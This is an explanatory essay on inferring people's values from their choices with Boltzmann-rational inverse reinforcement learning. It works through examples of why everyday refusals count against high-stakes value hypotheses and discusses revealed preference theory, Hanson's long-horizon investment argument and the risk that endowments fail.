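# Inferring values from behaviour when people rarely act on what they say they value

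## How a noisy-rationality model infers values from choices

Value inference means working out what a person cares about from what they do. Economists have long estimated preferences from purchases and journeys. Since about 2000, computer scientists have done the same under the name inverse reinforcement learning, partly so that a machine can act for someone without anyone writing down that person's goals. Both groups usually assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose with some randomness but pick better options more often than worse ones. Preferences that an observer infers from a person's choices are called revealed preferences, and those inferred from what the person says are called stated preferences.

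What people say they value can differ from what their choices suggest. For example, a woman might say that the fate of future generations matters greatly to her. In a year she makes about a thousand purchases, gives a little to an animal shelter and votes twice, and almost none of this concerns people not yet born. On any day of that year she could have sent twenty dollars to a project meant to help them. Depending on how it calculates, a machine that watches her and must then act on her behalf might conclude that she cares about the future roughly as much as she acts on it, or that she cares a great deal but either her will is weak or the machine's model of how people turn values into purchases is wrong.

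### Hypotheses, likelihoods and one box of eggs

A value hypothesis is a candidate utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the person cares about it. (Computer scientists often call utility "reward".) The machine starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any choices. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that the person would make the observed choice if the hypothesis were true. Using Bayes' theorem, the machine multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the choice.

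The likelihood comes from the noisy-rationality rule, also called the Boltzmann or softmax rule:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta U(b))}$$

Here U(a) is the utility of option a, and the sum runs over every option the person had. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the probabilities respond to differences in utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they take the best option approaches 1.

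In a simpler example, the woman chooses between standard eggs and free-range eggs that taste the same but cost two dollars more a box. On one hypothesis, better conditions for the hens are worth three dollars a box to her, so buying free-range leaves her one dollar better off than buying standard. On the other, they are worth nothing to her, so buying free-range leaves her two dollars worse off. With utility measured in dollars and β set to 1, the formula gives a 27% chance that she takes the standard box if the hens matter to her, and an 88% chance if they do not. The machine starts at 50% for each hypothesis. After it observes her taking the standard box, the probability that the hens matter to her falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88), or about 23%.

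The two likelihoods affect this calculation only through their ratio, as outlined in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024). Each further purchase multiplies in another ratio. Five standard boxes in a row lower the probability that she cares about the hens to 0.3%. Four standard boxes and one free-range box leave it at 5%, because a free-range purchase is about six times as likely if she cares. The value of β determines how fast the probability changes. With β at 0.1, the first standard box would have lowered it only from 50% to 46%, and with β at 10, to about one in 22,000.

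Multiplying the ratios assumes that each purchase is an independent piece of evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this by assuming that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, which does not change with what she did or saw before. Shoppers may not behave this way. If a shopper decided once and has repeated that choice ever since without reconsidering it, five purchases provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than five.

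The rule also applies to behaviour other than purchases. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as noisy choices from a set of options, even when nobody presented those options to the person. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act is evidence that she prefers a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do. By the same reasoning, not sending the twenty dollars is a choice, and so is not sending it the next day. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess the option set may guess wrong, which makes the inference about values less reliable. This matters for omissions, because a woman who has never heard of any project for future generations has not turned one down.

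The same formula can apply to speech. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that researchers have extended the rule to direct comparisons, where a person says which of two options is better. The machine could therefore count the woman's statement about future generations as data alongside her shopping, provided someone decides how noisy such statements are.

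### Choice noise as the unit of utility

Divide the probability of one option by the probability of another and take the logarithm, and the softmax rule becomes

$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,[U(a) - U(b)]$$

Choices provide information about utility only through the right-hand side of the equation, where a constant added to every utility cancels out. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe this in terms of identification, which asks whether even an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one explanation. In their terms, the data identify differences in value but not its absolute levels.

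Choices don't determine the size of the utility differences either, because β and U appear only as a product. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In the egg example, the gaps become +2 and −4 with β at 0.5, and the chance of a free-range purchase is still 73% on one hypothesis and 12% on the other. We could not distinguish the original utilities and β from the rescaled ones however many purchases we observed. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the duality of β and reward scale, and concludes that any claim about the "right" β is vacuous until the scale of utility is fixed.

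The usual solution is to set β to 1 by convention, which expresses utilities in units of choice noise. A person then picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their utilities differ by one unit, 88% at two units, and 99.3% at five. A hypothesis that puts one option a thousand units above another therefore implies that the person will practically never choose the worse one. High-stakes value hypotheses, on which some outcomes matter vastly more than everyday goods, make predictions of this kind, and they lose credibility when everyday choices do not match them.

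The hypotheses need a common unit of utility because a machine that is unsure what someone values has to average across them. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a program has a probability for each of several reward functions, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for their probability-weighted mean. Suppose the machine buys the eggs after that first observation, with 23% on "the hens matter" and 77% on "they do not". The free-range box is worth +1 on the first hypothesis and −2 on the second, an average of about −1.3, so the machine buys standard. If we multiply every utility in the first hypothesis by ten and divide its β by ten, the hypothesis fits her behaviour exactly as well as before, but the average rises to about +0.8 and the machine buys free-range. The machine can avoid this arbitrariness by holding β equal across all the hypotheses, so that one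 unit of noise means the same thing in each. In that sense, the unit comes from her behaviour. But the equality is an assumption that her choices cannot test, because they depend on β only through its product with utility.

### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax form in 1959 from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in the 1970s from random utility models, in which each person always chooses the option that is best for her, but an observer sees only part of what makes it best. The unseen part varies from occasion to occasion. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the observer's probabilities are softmax probabilities.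 John Rust extended the model in 1987 to sequences of decisions, in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options.

According to Rawat and Rust, the first softmax likelihood in inverse reinforcement learning was Ramachandran and Amir's in 2007, which, unlike McFadden's model, treats the randomness as error. The person is trying to get the best result and sometimes misses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise describes the rule as a model of someone's inability to optimise the true reward. The formula is the same on both readings, so the woman's purchases have the same probability, but they mean different things. If the hens do matter to her and she takes the standard box, McFadden's model implies that she had some reason the machine could not observe, and that the standard box was better for her that day. The error reading implies that she chose the worse box by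 mistake.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a third derivation and tested it on real drivers. They used the principle of maximum entropy to find the one probability distribution over whole routes that matched the average features of the routes drivers had taken (miles of each type of road, number of left turns and so on) and was otherwise as even as possible. In that distribution, a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The team collected GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They learned the drivers' preferences from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route.

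An earlier softmax model, which applied the rule at each junction instead of to whole routes, reached between 77% and 78%. So most of the gain came from learning the drivers' preferences, and little came from the newer form of the rule. Ziebart and colleagues reported the learned costs in seconds of driving. Seconds or dollars work as a common unit when the rival hypotheses assign the same value to a second or a dollar. A hypothesis on which a dollar matters mainly for what it could do for future generations assigns it a different value.

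The approach has since been used on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips, improving route quality by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that the method recovers tastes from ordinary choices. But these travellers wanted to get somewhere and their options differed mostly by minutes, so the result gives little guidance about a value that is supposed to matter thousands of times more than anything else in the person's day.

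### What a derivation from axioms adds

Softmax spread through reinforcement learning largely because it was convenient. Pitis asks what would make it the correct rule, and answers with a set of axioms. Utilities come first, from the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which give a scale on which differences mean something. Then comes a version of Luce's condition: the ratio of the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their utilities. Write ψ(d) for the ratio that goes with a difference d. If a beats b by d₁ and b beats c by d₂, then a beats c by d₁ + d₂. The ratio of a to c is also the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

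$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

If better options must also get higher probabilities, the only functions that satisfy the equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero, which gives the softmax rule. If a one-unit gap multiplies the odds by some factor, a two-unit gap multiplies them by that factor squared, so the odds against the worse option grow very fast as the gap widens.

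Pitis credits this much to Luce and adds a second condition, which ties the probability of choosing an option to how much value the person would lose if that option were no longer available. With some assumptions about decisions over time, the two conditions imply the equations that many reinforcement learning programs already use for sequences of choices.

The theorem shows that an agent that obeys the axioms chooses by softmax, not that people do. Pitis says explicitly that the axioms prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe human beings. A well-known reason to doubt that people obey the axioms is what economists call the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose the woman is exactly indifferent between keeping her twenty dollars and giving them to a certain charity. Softmax puts the chance of a gift at 50%. If she is offered ten charities that differ only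 in name, all with the same utility, the chance rises to ten in eleven, or 91%. Hardly anyone would expect a longer list of near-identical charities to have that effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways that no amount of random noise captures.

The derivation also needs at least three options. With only two, as Pitis notes, any rule on which the better option's probability rises with the gap in utility satisfies Luce's condition, so the exponential is only one of many candidates. A decision to give or not to give is naturally a two-option choice. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the Bayesian framework accepts any model of the chooser, each with its own likelihood. Suppose the machine assumed that the woman takes the worse box 5% of the time, however large the gap. One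 standard box would then bring "the hens matter" down from 50% to 5%, where softmax with β at 1 left it at 23%. If the hypothesis were that the hens are worth a thousand dollars a box to her, the same purchase would still leave it at 5%, but softmax would put it at practically zero.

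## Why everyday choices count against high-stakes value hypotheses

Suppose the woman who says future generations matter to her gets 1,000 chances to make a small gift that would help people in the distant future. The money for each gift is worth 5 units of utility to her, a figure the machine takes from her other purchases, and β is set to 1. She gives 10 times and refuses 990 times.

What she gets back from a gift depends on two numbers. The weight, w, is how much one unit of the outcome, such as one future life, counts in her utility. The expected effect, x, is how many units of that outcome she expects the gift to bring about. If a future life is worth 40 units to her and she expects a gift to add a hundredth of a life, wx is 0.4. Giving changes her utility by wx − 5, so under noisy rationality

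$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5 - wx)}$$

Her record is most likely when this probability equals her actual rate of giving, 1%. The log odds are then ln(10/990) ≈ −4.6. Setting wx − 5 = −4.6 gives wx ≈ 0.4, so a gift is worth about 8% of what it costs her.

Her record rules out values above this estimate much more strongly than values below it. Someone who cared nothing for future people (wx = 0) would still give about 7 times in 1,000 through noise alone, so ten gifts are only twice as likely at wx = 0.4 as at wx = 0. At wx = 2, still less than half the cost of a gift, the formula predicts 47 gifts, and her record is about six billion times less likely than at wx = 0.4.

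### How the loss grows with the stakes

Under a high-stakes value hypothesis, each gift might be worth 50 units to her. Giving would then leave her 45 units better off, so the probability of a single refusal is about e^−45, or three in a hundred billion billion. The ten gifts fit this hypothesis almost perfectly, but the machine has to multiply in that probability for each of the 990 refusals. The natural logarithm of the result is about −44,550, compared with −56 for the best fit, a gap of roughly 44,500 units. Every 2.3 units is a factor of ten, so the ratio between the two likelihoods has more than 19,000 digits.

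This loss of credibility is the discount. A strong prior can't make up for it, because the machine adds only the logarithm of the prior odds to the total. Prior odds of a billion to one in favour of the high-stakes hypothesis over the best fit would add 20.7 units, less than half of what one refusal subtracts.

The higher the stakes a hypothesis claims, the less credible the refusals make it. Once wx is well above 5, each further unit divides the probability of every refusal by e, so 990 refusals add 990 units to the loss. The machine averages utilities across hypotheses, but under pure noisy rationality a hypothesis with very low credibility still can't sway its decisions by putting more at stake. The stakes rise in proportion to wx while the credibility falls exponentially, so their product shrinks towards zero.

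The table shows how far each value of wx falls below the best fit, in natural-log units. The last column assumes that the woman makes 1% of her choices at random.

| Worth of one gift (wx) | Chance of a single refusal, softmax only | Shortfall, softmax only | Shortfall with 1% random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 637 | 637 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 4,900 | 4,350 |
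| 50 | e^−45 | 44,500 | 5,190 |
| 1,000 | e^−995 | 985,000 | 5,190 |

The figure of 44,500 depends on softmax's assumption about how much rarer mistakes become as they get larger. Random utility models, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as an alternative, allow other noise distributions, and the choice makes a large difference here. Softmax puts the chance of a 5-unit mistake at 0.67%. If the noise followed a normal distribution that matched this figure, the chance of a 45-unit mistake would be about e^−252. If a mistake nine times as large were only nine times as rare, the chance would be one in 1,300. We can learn little about which is right from ordinary purchases, because people seldom face a 45-unit gap when they buy eggs. Even under the most generous of these assumptions, the hypothesis loses thousands of units, so we can be more confident in the direction of the result than in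 its size.

She may choose more noisily when asked for a gift than when shopping. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, so that a person can be careful in one setting and erratic in another. But even if β fell to zero whenever she considered a gift, she would choose at random and give about 500 times, and the high-stakes hypothesis would still trail by 637 units. A softmax chooser with a positive β takes the worse option less than half the time. So if giving would leave her better off and she refuses 99 times in 100, something other than this kind of noise is making her more likely to refuse.

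### Choices that cannot affect the outcome

Only choices that she believes affect future people count in this calculation. When she picks one loaf of bread over another, she expects the same number of future lives either way, so the term wx is the same for both options and cancels out. No number of such choices would change the machine's estimate of w. Refusing to make a gift she believes is useless wouldn't change it either, because x is then zero and every hypothesis predicts that she will refuse.

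The number 1,000 therefore depends on what the observer counts as a refusal. When she buys bread, she could have sent the money to future people instead, so an observer might count the purchase as another refusal. Counting every purchase this way multiplies the refusals and so increases the discount. Jeon and colleagues' warning about guessing someone's options wrongly is especially relevant here, because an observer can make the discount almost as large as he likes by adding options she never considered. The example avoids this problem by supposing that she faced each of the 1,000 choices and knew it.

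### When some choices are random

People press the wrong button, misread forms and answer without thinking, sometimes when a great deal is at stake. We can allow for this simply by supposing that the woman decides by coin toss 1% of the time and otherwise follows the softmax rule. The 1% is illustrative, but any minimum rate of random choice above zero changes the argument.

Half of the coin tosses produce a refusal, so the probability of a refusal never drops below 0.5%, however much a gift is worth to her. The ordinary hypotheses give it a probability close to 1. Each refusal therefore lowers the odds of the high-stakes hypothesis against the ordinary ones by a factor of at most about 200. Over 990 independent refusals, the loss is still about 5,190 natural-log units, and no reasonable prior makes up for that. But the loss no longer grows with the value of a gift, so a hypothesis on which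 a gift is worth 50 units fits her behaviour as well as one on which it is worth 50 million.

That leaves a problem when hypotheses have no limit on their stakes. Suppose the prior halves the probability of a value each time the value doubles, so that 100 units is half as likely as 50, 200 is half as likely as 100, and so on. Each doubling adds the same amount to the average, which is therefore infinite. With pure softmax, her refusals reduce the contributions of higher values so sharply that the average becomes finite. With a random floor, they reduce the contributions of all high values by the same factor, so the average remains infinite however many times she refuses. To avoid this, the machine needs either a limit on the stakes it will consider or a prior that falls faster.

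The floor protects high-stakes hypotheses from some of their losses, but it also removes the evidence that she cares even a little about future people. With 1% of choices random, someone with no concern for them would make about 12 gifts in 1,000 choices, 5 from coin tosses and nearly 7 from ordinary softmax noise. She made 10, so the best-fitting weight is now zero, and her record is about twice as likely at zero as at 0.4.

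We also can't raise the floor freely to soften the discount. If 10% of her choices were coin tosses between giving and refusing, she would have made at least 50 gifts. Given her record, at most about 2% of her choices could have been random in this way. This limit doesn't apply to lapses that lead only to refusals, such as forgetting to answer.

### When one habit settles many choices

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of the refusals together, as though the woman made 990 independent decisions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) criticised the standard softmax model for this assumption in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. Once a person's goal is known, the model treats her choice today as independent of her choice yesterday in the same situation. People are more consistent than that, whether because of biases, muscle memory or a limited capacity to think things through.

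Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but for four days she takes route A. The standard model assumes that the noise in each day's choice is independent, so an observer who uses it and knows the value of each route still predicts with high confidence that she will take route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan's model instead treats her as having made a noisy choice of policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and after four days it predicts route A. They tested their model on *Overcooked*, a computer game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted people's moves far better than the standard model did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data.

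In these tests the observer already knew what the players wanted. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that a more accurate model of behaviour will lead to more accurate inferences about values, but the game does not test this. An observer who is still learning what the commuter values could mistake her habit for a liking for route A and so overcount the evidence, as with the shopper who chose her eggs once and never reconsidered.

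Whether a habit shrinks the discount by a factor of a thousand depends on how she acquired it. Laidlaw and Dragan's formula makes a policy's probability depend on its total return over time. On the high-stakes hypothesis, she loses 45 units each time she refuses, on 1,000 occasions. If she chose the policy of always refusing with the total loss in mind, and we ignore any discounting of later returns, the odds of her choosing it over always giving are about e^−45,000. That single choice counts as strongly against the hypothesis as a thousand separate refusals. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that their model, like the standard one, may perform poorly when someone's behaviour is very far from optimal.

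The discount shrinks if people sometimes pick up habits at random, as they sometimes make single choices at random. Suppose one habit settled all 1,000 of the woman's choices, including the occasional gift, and there was a 1% chance that she picked it up by something like a coin toss. The 1,000 choices together then lower the odds of the high-stakes hypothesis by a factor of about 200, instead of each choice lowering them separately. If the machine began at 50% for that hypothesis and 50% for the view that she does not care, it ends at about 0.5% for the high-stakes hypothesis.

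At that level the size of the stakes matters again. Suppose the machine can make the next gift for her, at a cost of 5 units. If the gift is worth 50 units under the high-stakes hypothesis, that hypothesis's 0.5% share adds about a quarter of a unit to the average, so the machine doesn't give. If the gift is worth 2,000 units, the share adds about 10 and the machine gives. The machine switches at about 1,000 units, or 200 times the cost.

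This is a general property of averaging across hypotheses. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* explains that the probability of a value hypothesis sets the rate at which a machine trades it off against the others, not a share of resources reserved for it. Depending on the stakes, a hypothesis at 0.5% may get none of the woman's budget or all of it, rather than 0.5%. A reply to the essay argues that this all-or-nothing result requires utility to be roughly linear in resources, since the machine can keep a minimum for a value that suffers steep losses when something essential runs out. The essay also mentions an alternative, in which the machine raises each utility to the power of its hypothesis's probability and multiplies the results. Under this rule, making one hypothesis's stakes a thousand times larger multiplies every option's score by the same number, so no decision changes. The essay says the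 alternative is likely to have its own problems, one of which is that it only makes sense when every utility is positive.

The discount therefore depends heavily on how many separate decisions lie behind a person's behaviour. If there was one, stakes a few hundred times larger are enough to outweigh the penalty. If there were three, each with a penalty capped at a factor of 200, the stakes need to be eight million times larger, and if there were ten, about 10^23 times larger. If the woman reconsidered her giving once a month for a year, her refusals would again count heavily against the high-stakes hypothesis. The machine can't tell from a tally of 990 refusals how often she reconsidered. It would need other evidence, such as whether she changed her answer when her income or the request changed.

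### From a small gift to a large decision

These calculations limit what one small gift can be worth to her, but they do not set the same limit on larger decisions. Suppose the machine must make a choice on her behalf that would have a million times the effect of one gift. If w stays the same and x is a million times larger, wx rises from 0.4 to about 400,000 units. A value that barely shows in her spending would then dominate the decision, and the machine should accept a cost to her of up to 80,000 times the price of the gift she refused 990 times out of 1,000.

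Doubting the estimate of 0.4 does little to avoid this. Suppose the machine starts by assigning a 50% probability to wx = 0.4 and 50% to wx = 0. After her 1,000 choices, it would assign about 67% to wx = 0.4 under the pure softmax model, and the large decision would be worth about 270,000 units on average. With 1% random choices, the figures fall to 31% and 125,000. For the average to drop below the cost of a single gift, the machine would have to put the probability that she has even this slight concern below 1 in 80,000. Her choices can't justify that much confidence, because they hardly distinguish a slight concern from none.

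Much therefore depends on whether we may multiply by a million. In some cases that assumption is hard to reject. Suppose a gift lowers the chance of some catastrophe by one in a billion, and the large decision lowers the chance of the same catastrophe by one in a thousand. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability, so the decision is worth exactly a million times as much as the gift, whatever she thinks about large numbers of people. People may not follow the theory, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the finding that people misjudge high and low probabilities, which helped lead psychologists to develop prospect theory as a rival account. But if she misjudges a chance of one in a billion, the machine also misread her small gifts, and the figure of 0.4 was unreliable even before it was multiplied.

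When the million refers to the number of people helped, the theory doesn't specify how her concern rises with that number. It might rise in proportion, so that a million times as many people matter a million times as much. If it rises with the square root, the large decision is worth 400 units. If it rises with the logarithm, scaled to give 0.4 for one gift, the decision is worth about 8 units, less than the cost of two gifts. We can't tell from her record which of these is right, because her ten gifts together cover only a tiny part of the range.

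The choice between them depends on what she cares about. If she cares about how many people in the future live well, a straight line is a sensible guess, because the total is so large that a million gifts may barely change it, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. But if she cares mainly about having done her share, the first few gifts could satisfy most of that wish, and a decision that helped a million times as many people would not satisfy it a million times as well.

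Some evidence suggests that people's giving does not follow any of these curves. In *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor write that people today typically behave as if they spend a fixed fraction of their resources on goods they value for moral reasons, regardless of price. Even when people learn that some charities do enormous amounts of good per dollar, they very rarely cut their other spending to give more to them. A person whose selfish and moral parts bargained over the budget could behave in the same way.

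If the woman is like this, her ten gifts reflect a fixed budget of 1% and do not measure w. If each gift helped ten times as many people, then on the linear account wx would rise to 4 and she would give 27% of the time, while on the fixed-budget account she would still give 1% of the time. The observation about charities therefore casts doubt both on the step from a small gift to a large decision and on the formula that produced the figure of 0.4, since that formula assumes that how often she gives depends on how much a gift helps.

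### Small weights once self-interest is satisfied

Small altruistic weights can also matter more as people get richer, even if a single gift does no more good than before. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* about a future in which advanced AI has made people millions of times richer. Spending on oneself usually has rapidly diminishing returns, since a second house adds less than the first. Returns to helping others diminish more slowly and perhaps not at all, since the next person helped gains as much as the last. As people grow richer, each extra dollar they spend on themselves does less for them, until even those with only a weak wish to do good would rather spend it on others.

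The change can be abrupt. Suppose the woman's utility is the square root of the dollars she spends on herself in a year, plus 0.001 for every dollar she gives to future people. An extra dollar spent on herself adds more utility than a dollar given away until her own spending reaches $250,000, and less after that. On an income of $50,000 she gives nothing. On $25 million, with the same values, she spends $250,000 on herself and gives away the other 99%. A machine that observed her only on the lower income could correctly infer that her concern for future people was slight, but that would be a poor guide to what she would do with a fortune.

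Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is a good argument that people will eventually spend most of their resources on the wants whose returns diminish most slowly, but they doubt that those wants will be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others may want more than their rivals have, which no amount of wealth can give everyone. If a selfish want has constant returns and a larger weight than the altruistic one, the person will spend each extra dollar on it, however rich they become.

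Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor give an example of this. A person's utility is the square root of what she spends on basic goods, plus 0.025 for each dollar she spends on simulated copies of herself, plus five trillionths for each dollar that anyone spends on something everyone values, such as new flourishing civilisations. If she alone controlled 100 trillion dollars, she would spend 400 dollars on basic goods, the rest on the copies and nothing on the shared good. More wealth alone would not change this, because a dollar spent on the copies always adds more to her utility than a dollar spent on the shared good.

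The result changes if ten billion people with these values share the money equally and can all bind themselves to contribute. Each dollar she gives up then brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, because everyone else pays too. The group spends 1 trillion dollars on basic goods and 99 trillion on the shared good. If they can't coordinate, they spend nothing on the shared good. An observer who saw only their separate purchases would have no sign that they valued it, although they would spend almost all of their resources on it if they decided jointly. This is the linear extension again, but here the increase in effect comes from other people's contributions. It depends on the same assumption that concern does not level off.

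There is less evidence that people do become more altruistic as they grow richer. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano says his impression is that people's concern becomes more universal as their basic needs are met, but he notes that he draws mostly on academics and intellectuals. Moorhouse and MacAskill look at billionaires, who met their basic needs long ago. They put billionaires' wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that within rich countries, richer people may even give a smaller proportion than poorer people.

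They treat the billionaire figure as weak evidence that even far greater wealth would not raise the altruistic share by much. The evidence does seem weak, because a person can keep a fortune in order to give it away later, and one year's donations would miss this. Still, if present fortunes were large enough to satisfy what billionaires want for themselves, we would expect most of that income to go to others. Either a billion dollars is not enough to satisfy those wants, or many billionaires care too little about strangers for it to show even at that level of wealth.

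## The view that the discount is correct because people care as little as they act

On one view, the woman's 990 refusals accurately reflect how much she cares about future generations. She says they matter greatly to her, but she took only ten of a thousand chances to help them, so they probably matter to her about as much as ten small gifts would suggest. If so, the machine was right to give up the high-stakes hypothesis, and anyone who still believed what she said would be wrong about her.

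The philosopher R. M. Hare opened *The Language of Morals* (1952) by claiming that the surest way to find out a person's moral principles is to study what they do. People can profess any principle and then ignore it, but their decisions about how to act show which principles they really hold. This fits his view that someone who sincerely says "I ought to give" accepts an instruction to herself, and that accepting an instruction involves acting on it when the occasion comes and she is able to. If the woman could easily give and almost never does, Hare would doubt that she means "ought" in the full sense.

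Hare added the condition that the person must know the relevant facts. Someone who walks past a drowning child because she thinks the child is playing reveals nothing about her principles. The condition is easy to meet for most purchases, since a shopper knows roughly what she gets for her money, but much harder to meet for choices about people who will live thousands of years from now.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a stricter view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They treat "she prefers A to B" as a statement about what she would choose, and a utility function as a compact record of such choices. On this definition, evidence about her feelings or her brain can neither support nor refute the record, and she can't prefer to help future people yet consistently choose not to. But we learn nothing new about her from the definition alone. It is also little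 help to the machine with a decision a million times larger than any she has faced, because she has made no choices of that size.

A common objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. If the woman throws away an appeal for money because she thinks the charity is a fraud, she hasn't shown that she is indifferent to the people it claims to help. Johanna Thoma, in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), accepts part of this objection. She argues that the theorist needs some facts about the chooser's mind to describe the options correctly, but can still treat preference as a pattern in choices between options described this way. In the example, the woman refused to send money to people she thought were swindlers. This seems to be the most defensible version of the view, but it requires us to know what she thought she was refusing.

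### Hanson's twelve-thousand-year investment

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people's failure to invest for the distant future shows that they don't care about it at all. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a blog post that set off a long debate about the argument, quotes his figures. Money that earns 2% a year for 12,000 years grows by a factor of

$$1.02^{12{,}000} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{103}$$

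Hanson assumes only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the people of that time will exist and receive the money, but the expected return is still about 10^100 dollars for every dollar invested. Even an investor who valued a dollar for those people at a billionth of a billionth of a dollar for herself would find this an absurdly good bargain. Since hardly anyone is eager to invest this way, Hanson asks how people can claim to care about the distant future "the tiniest bit". He adds that someone who spends a group's wealth as its representative should not assume that its members care much either.

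Many people seem to care about policies that affect the far future, but Hanson suspects that they want to control the future, and to have later generations celebrate their foresight, more than they want those generations to be happy. If he is right, a machine would be wrong to count the woman's vote for such a policy as evidence that she cares about anyone's welfare.

Hanson's *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* makes a similar argument without the long wait. He imagines a hole in space through which we can see another Earth, full of people much like us. Anything we throw in comes out a million times over on their side, so one gold coin becomes a million. Hanson asks how tempted we would be to throw things in, and how large the multiplier would have to be to make us indifferent. That multiplier would give a direct estimate of the weight w. If the woman started throwing coins in only when the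 multiplier reached 1,000, she would value a coin in a stranger's hands at about a thousandth of a coin in her own.

Hanson says compound interest gives us a similar hole into the future. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston, on condition that they invest it for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds had grown 35-fold and 76-fold after inflation, or 1.8% and 2.2% a year. Hanson asks why nobody has copied Franklin, and whether anyone cares to help people so far in the future.

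In the notation used for the woman's gifts, Hanson takes the expected effect x to be so large that only someone with a weight w of practically zero would refuse. His conclusion therefore depends on whether x is that large and whether the people who refuse think it is.

### The risk of losing the money

One commenter on the blog post pointed out that Hanson let the money grow exponentially but allowed for losses with a single factor of 1 in 1,000. Wars, thefts and revolutions can destroy a fund in any year, so the risk of losing it also compounds. With a 1% risk of total loss each year, the fund's chance of surviving 12,000 years is about 4 × 10^−53.

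That answer isn't decisive, because multiplying that chance by the growth factor of 10^103 still gives an expected return of about 7 × 10^50 dollars on a dollar. Each year the money grows by 2% and has a 99% chance of surviving, so its expected value rises by a little under 1%, which compounds to that total over 12,000 years. The investment loses money in expectation only if the yearly risk exceeds about 1.96%.

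| Risk of total loss each year | Chance of surviving 12,000 years | Expected return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30% | 5 × 10^102 |
| 0.5% | 8 × 10^−27 | 10^77 |
| 1% | 4 × 10^−53 | 7 × 10^50 |
| 1.96% | 6 × 10^−104 | 1 |
| 4.5% | 10^−240 | 2 × 10^−137 |

The last row comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, who cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which is equivalent to a risk of about 4.5% a year. Gwern supported the estimate with historical cases. The Islamic world had tens of thousands of waqfs, charitable endowments meant to be permanent, and very few survive. Greek and Roman temples and hospitals also had endowments, and Gwern knows of none that exists today. Wealth can also make an institution a target. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before it lost its property there. Even a fund that nobody seizes may do badly. The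 trustees of Wellington R. Burt's estate turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over almost a century of extraordinary American growth.

A fund can also survive but stop serving its founder's purpose. Gwern notes that later managers can easily take over a charity with a loose charter, while one with a rigid charter may end up doing something useless. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that even if the money is spread across several funds, expropriation and value drift (a gradual change in an institution's aims) would lower expected returns in a way that historical market returns don't show.

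At a 2% return, the break-even mortality rate is about 86% a century. If the true rate is much lower, the expected return is enormous, and if it is 99%, the return is practically nothing. We can't tell from the records of past institutions which side of 86% the rate will fall on over the next 120 centuries.

The economist Philip Trammell replied that the failed endowments are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be. If a conqueror seizes all thousand endowments in a region, one event has caused a thousand closures. If such a conquest has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, a fund has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years, and if it fails, all its neighbours fail with it. Counting each closure separately is the same mistake as counting the woman's refusals as 990 decisions when one habit determined them all. Gwern answered that this dependence makes the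 estimate less certain but doesn't change the percentage.

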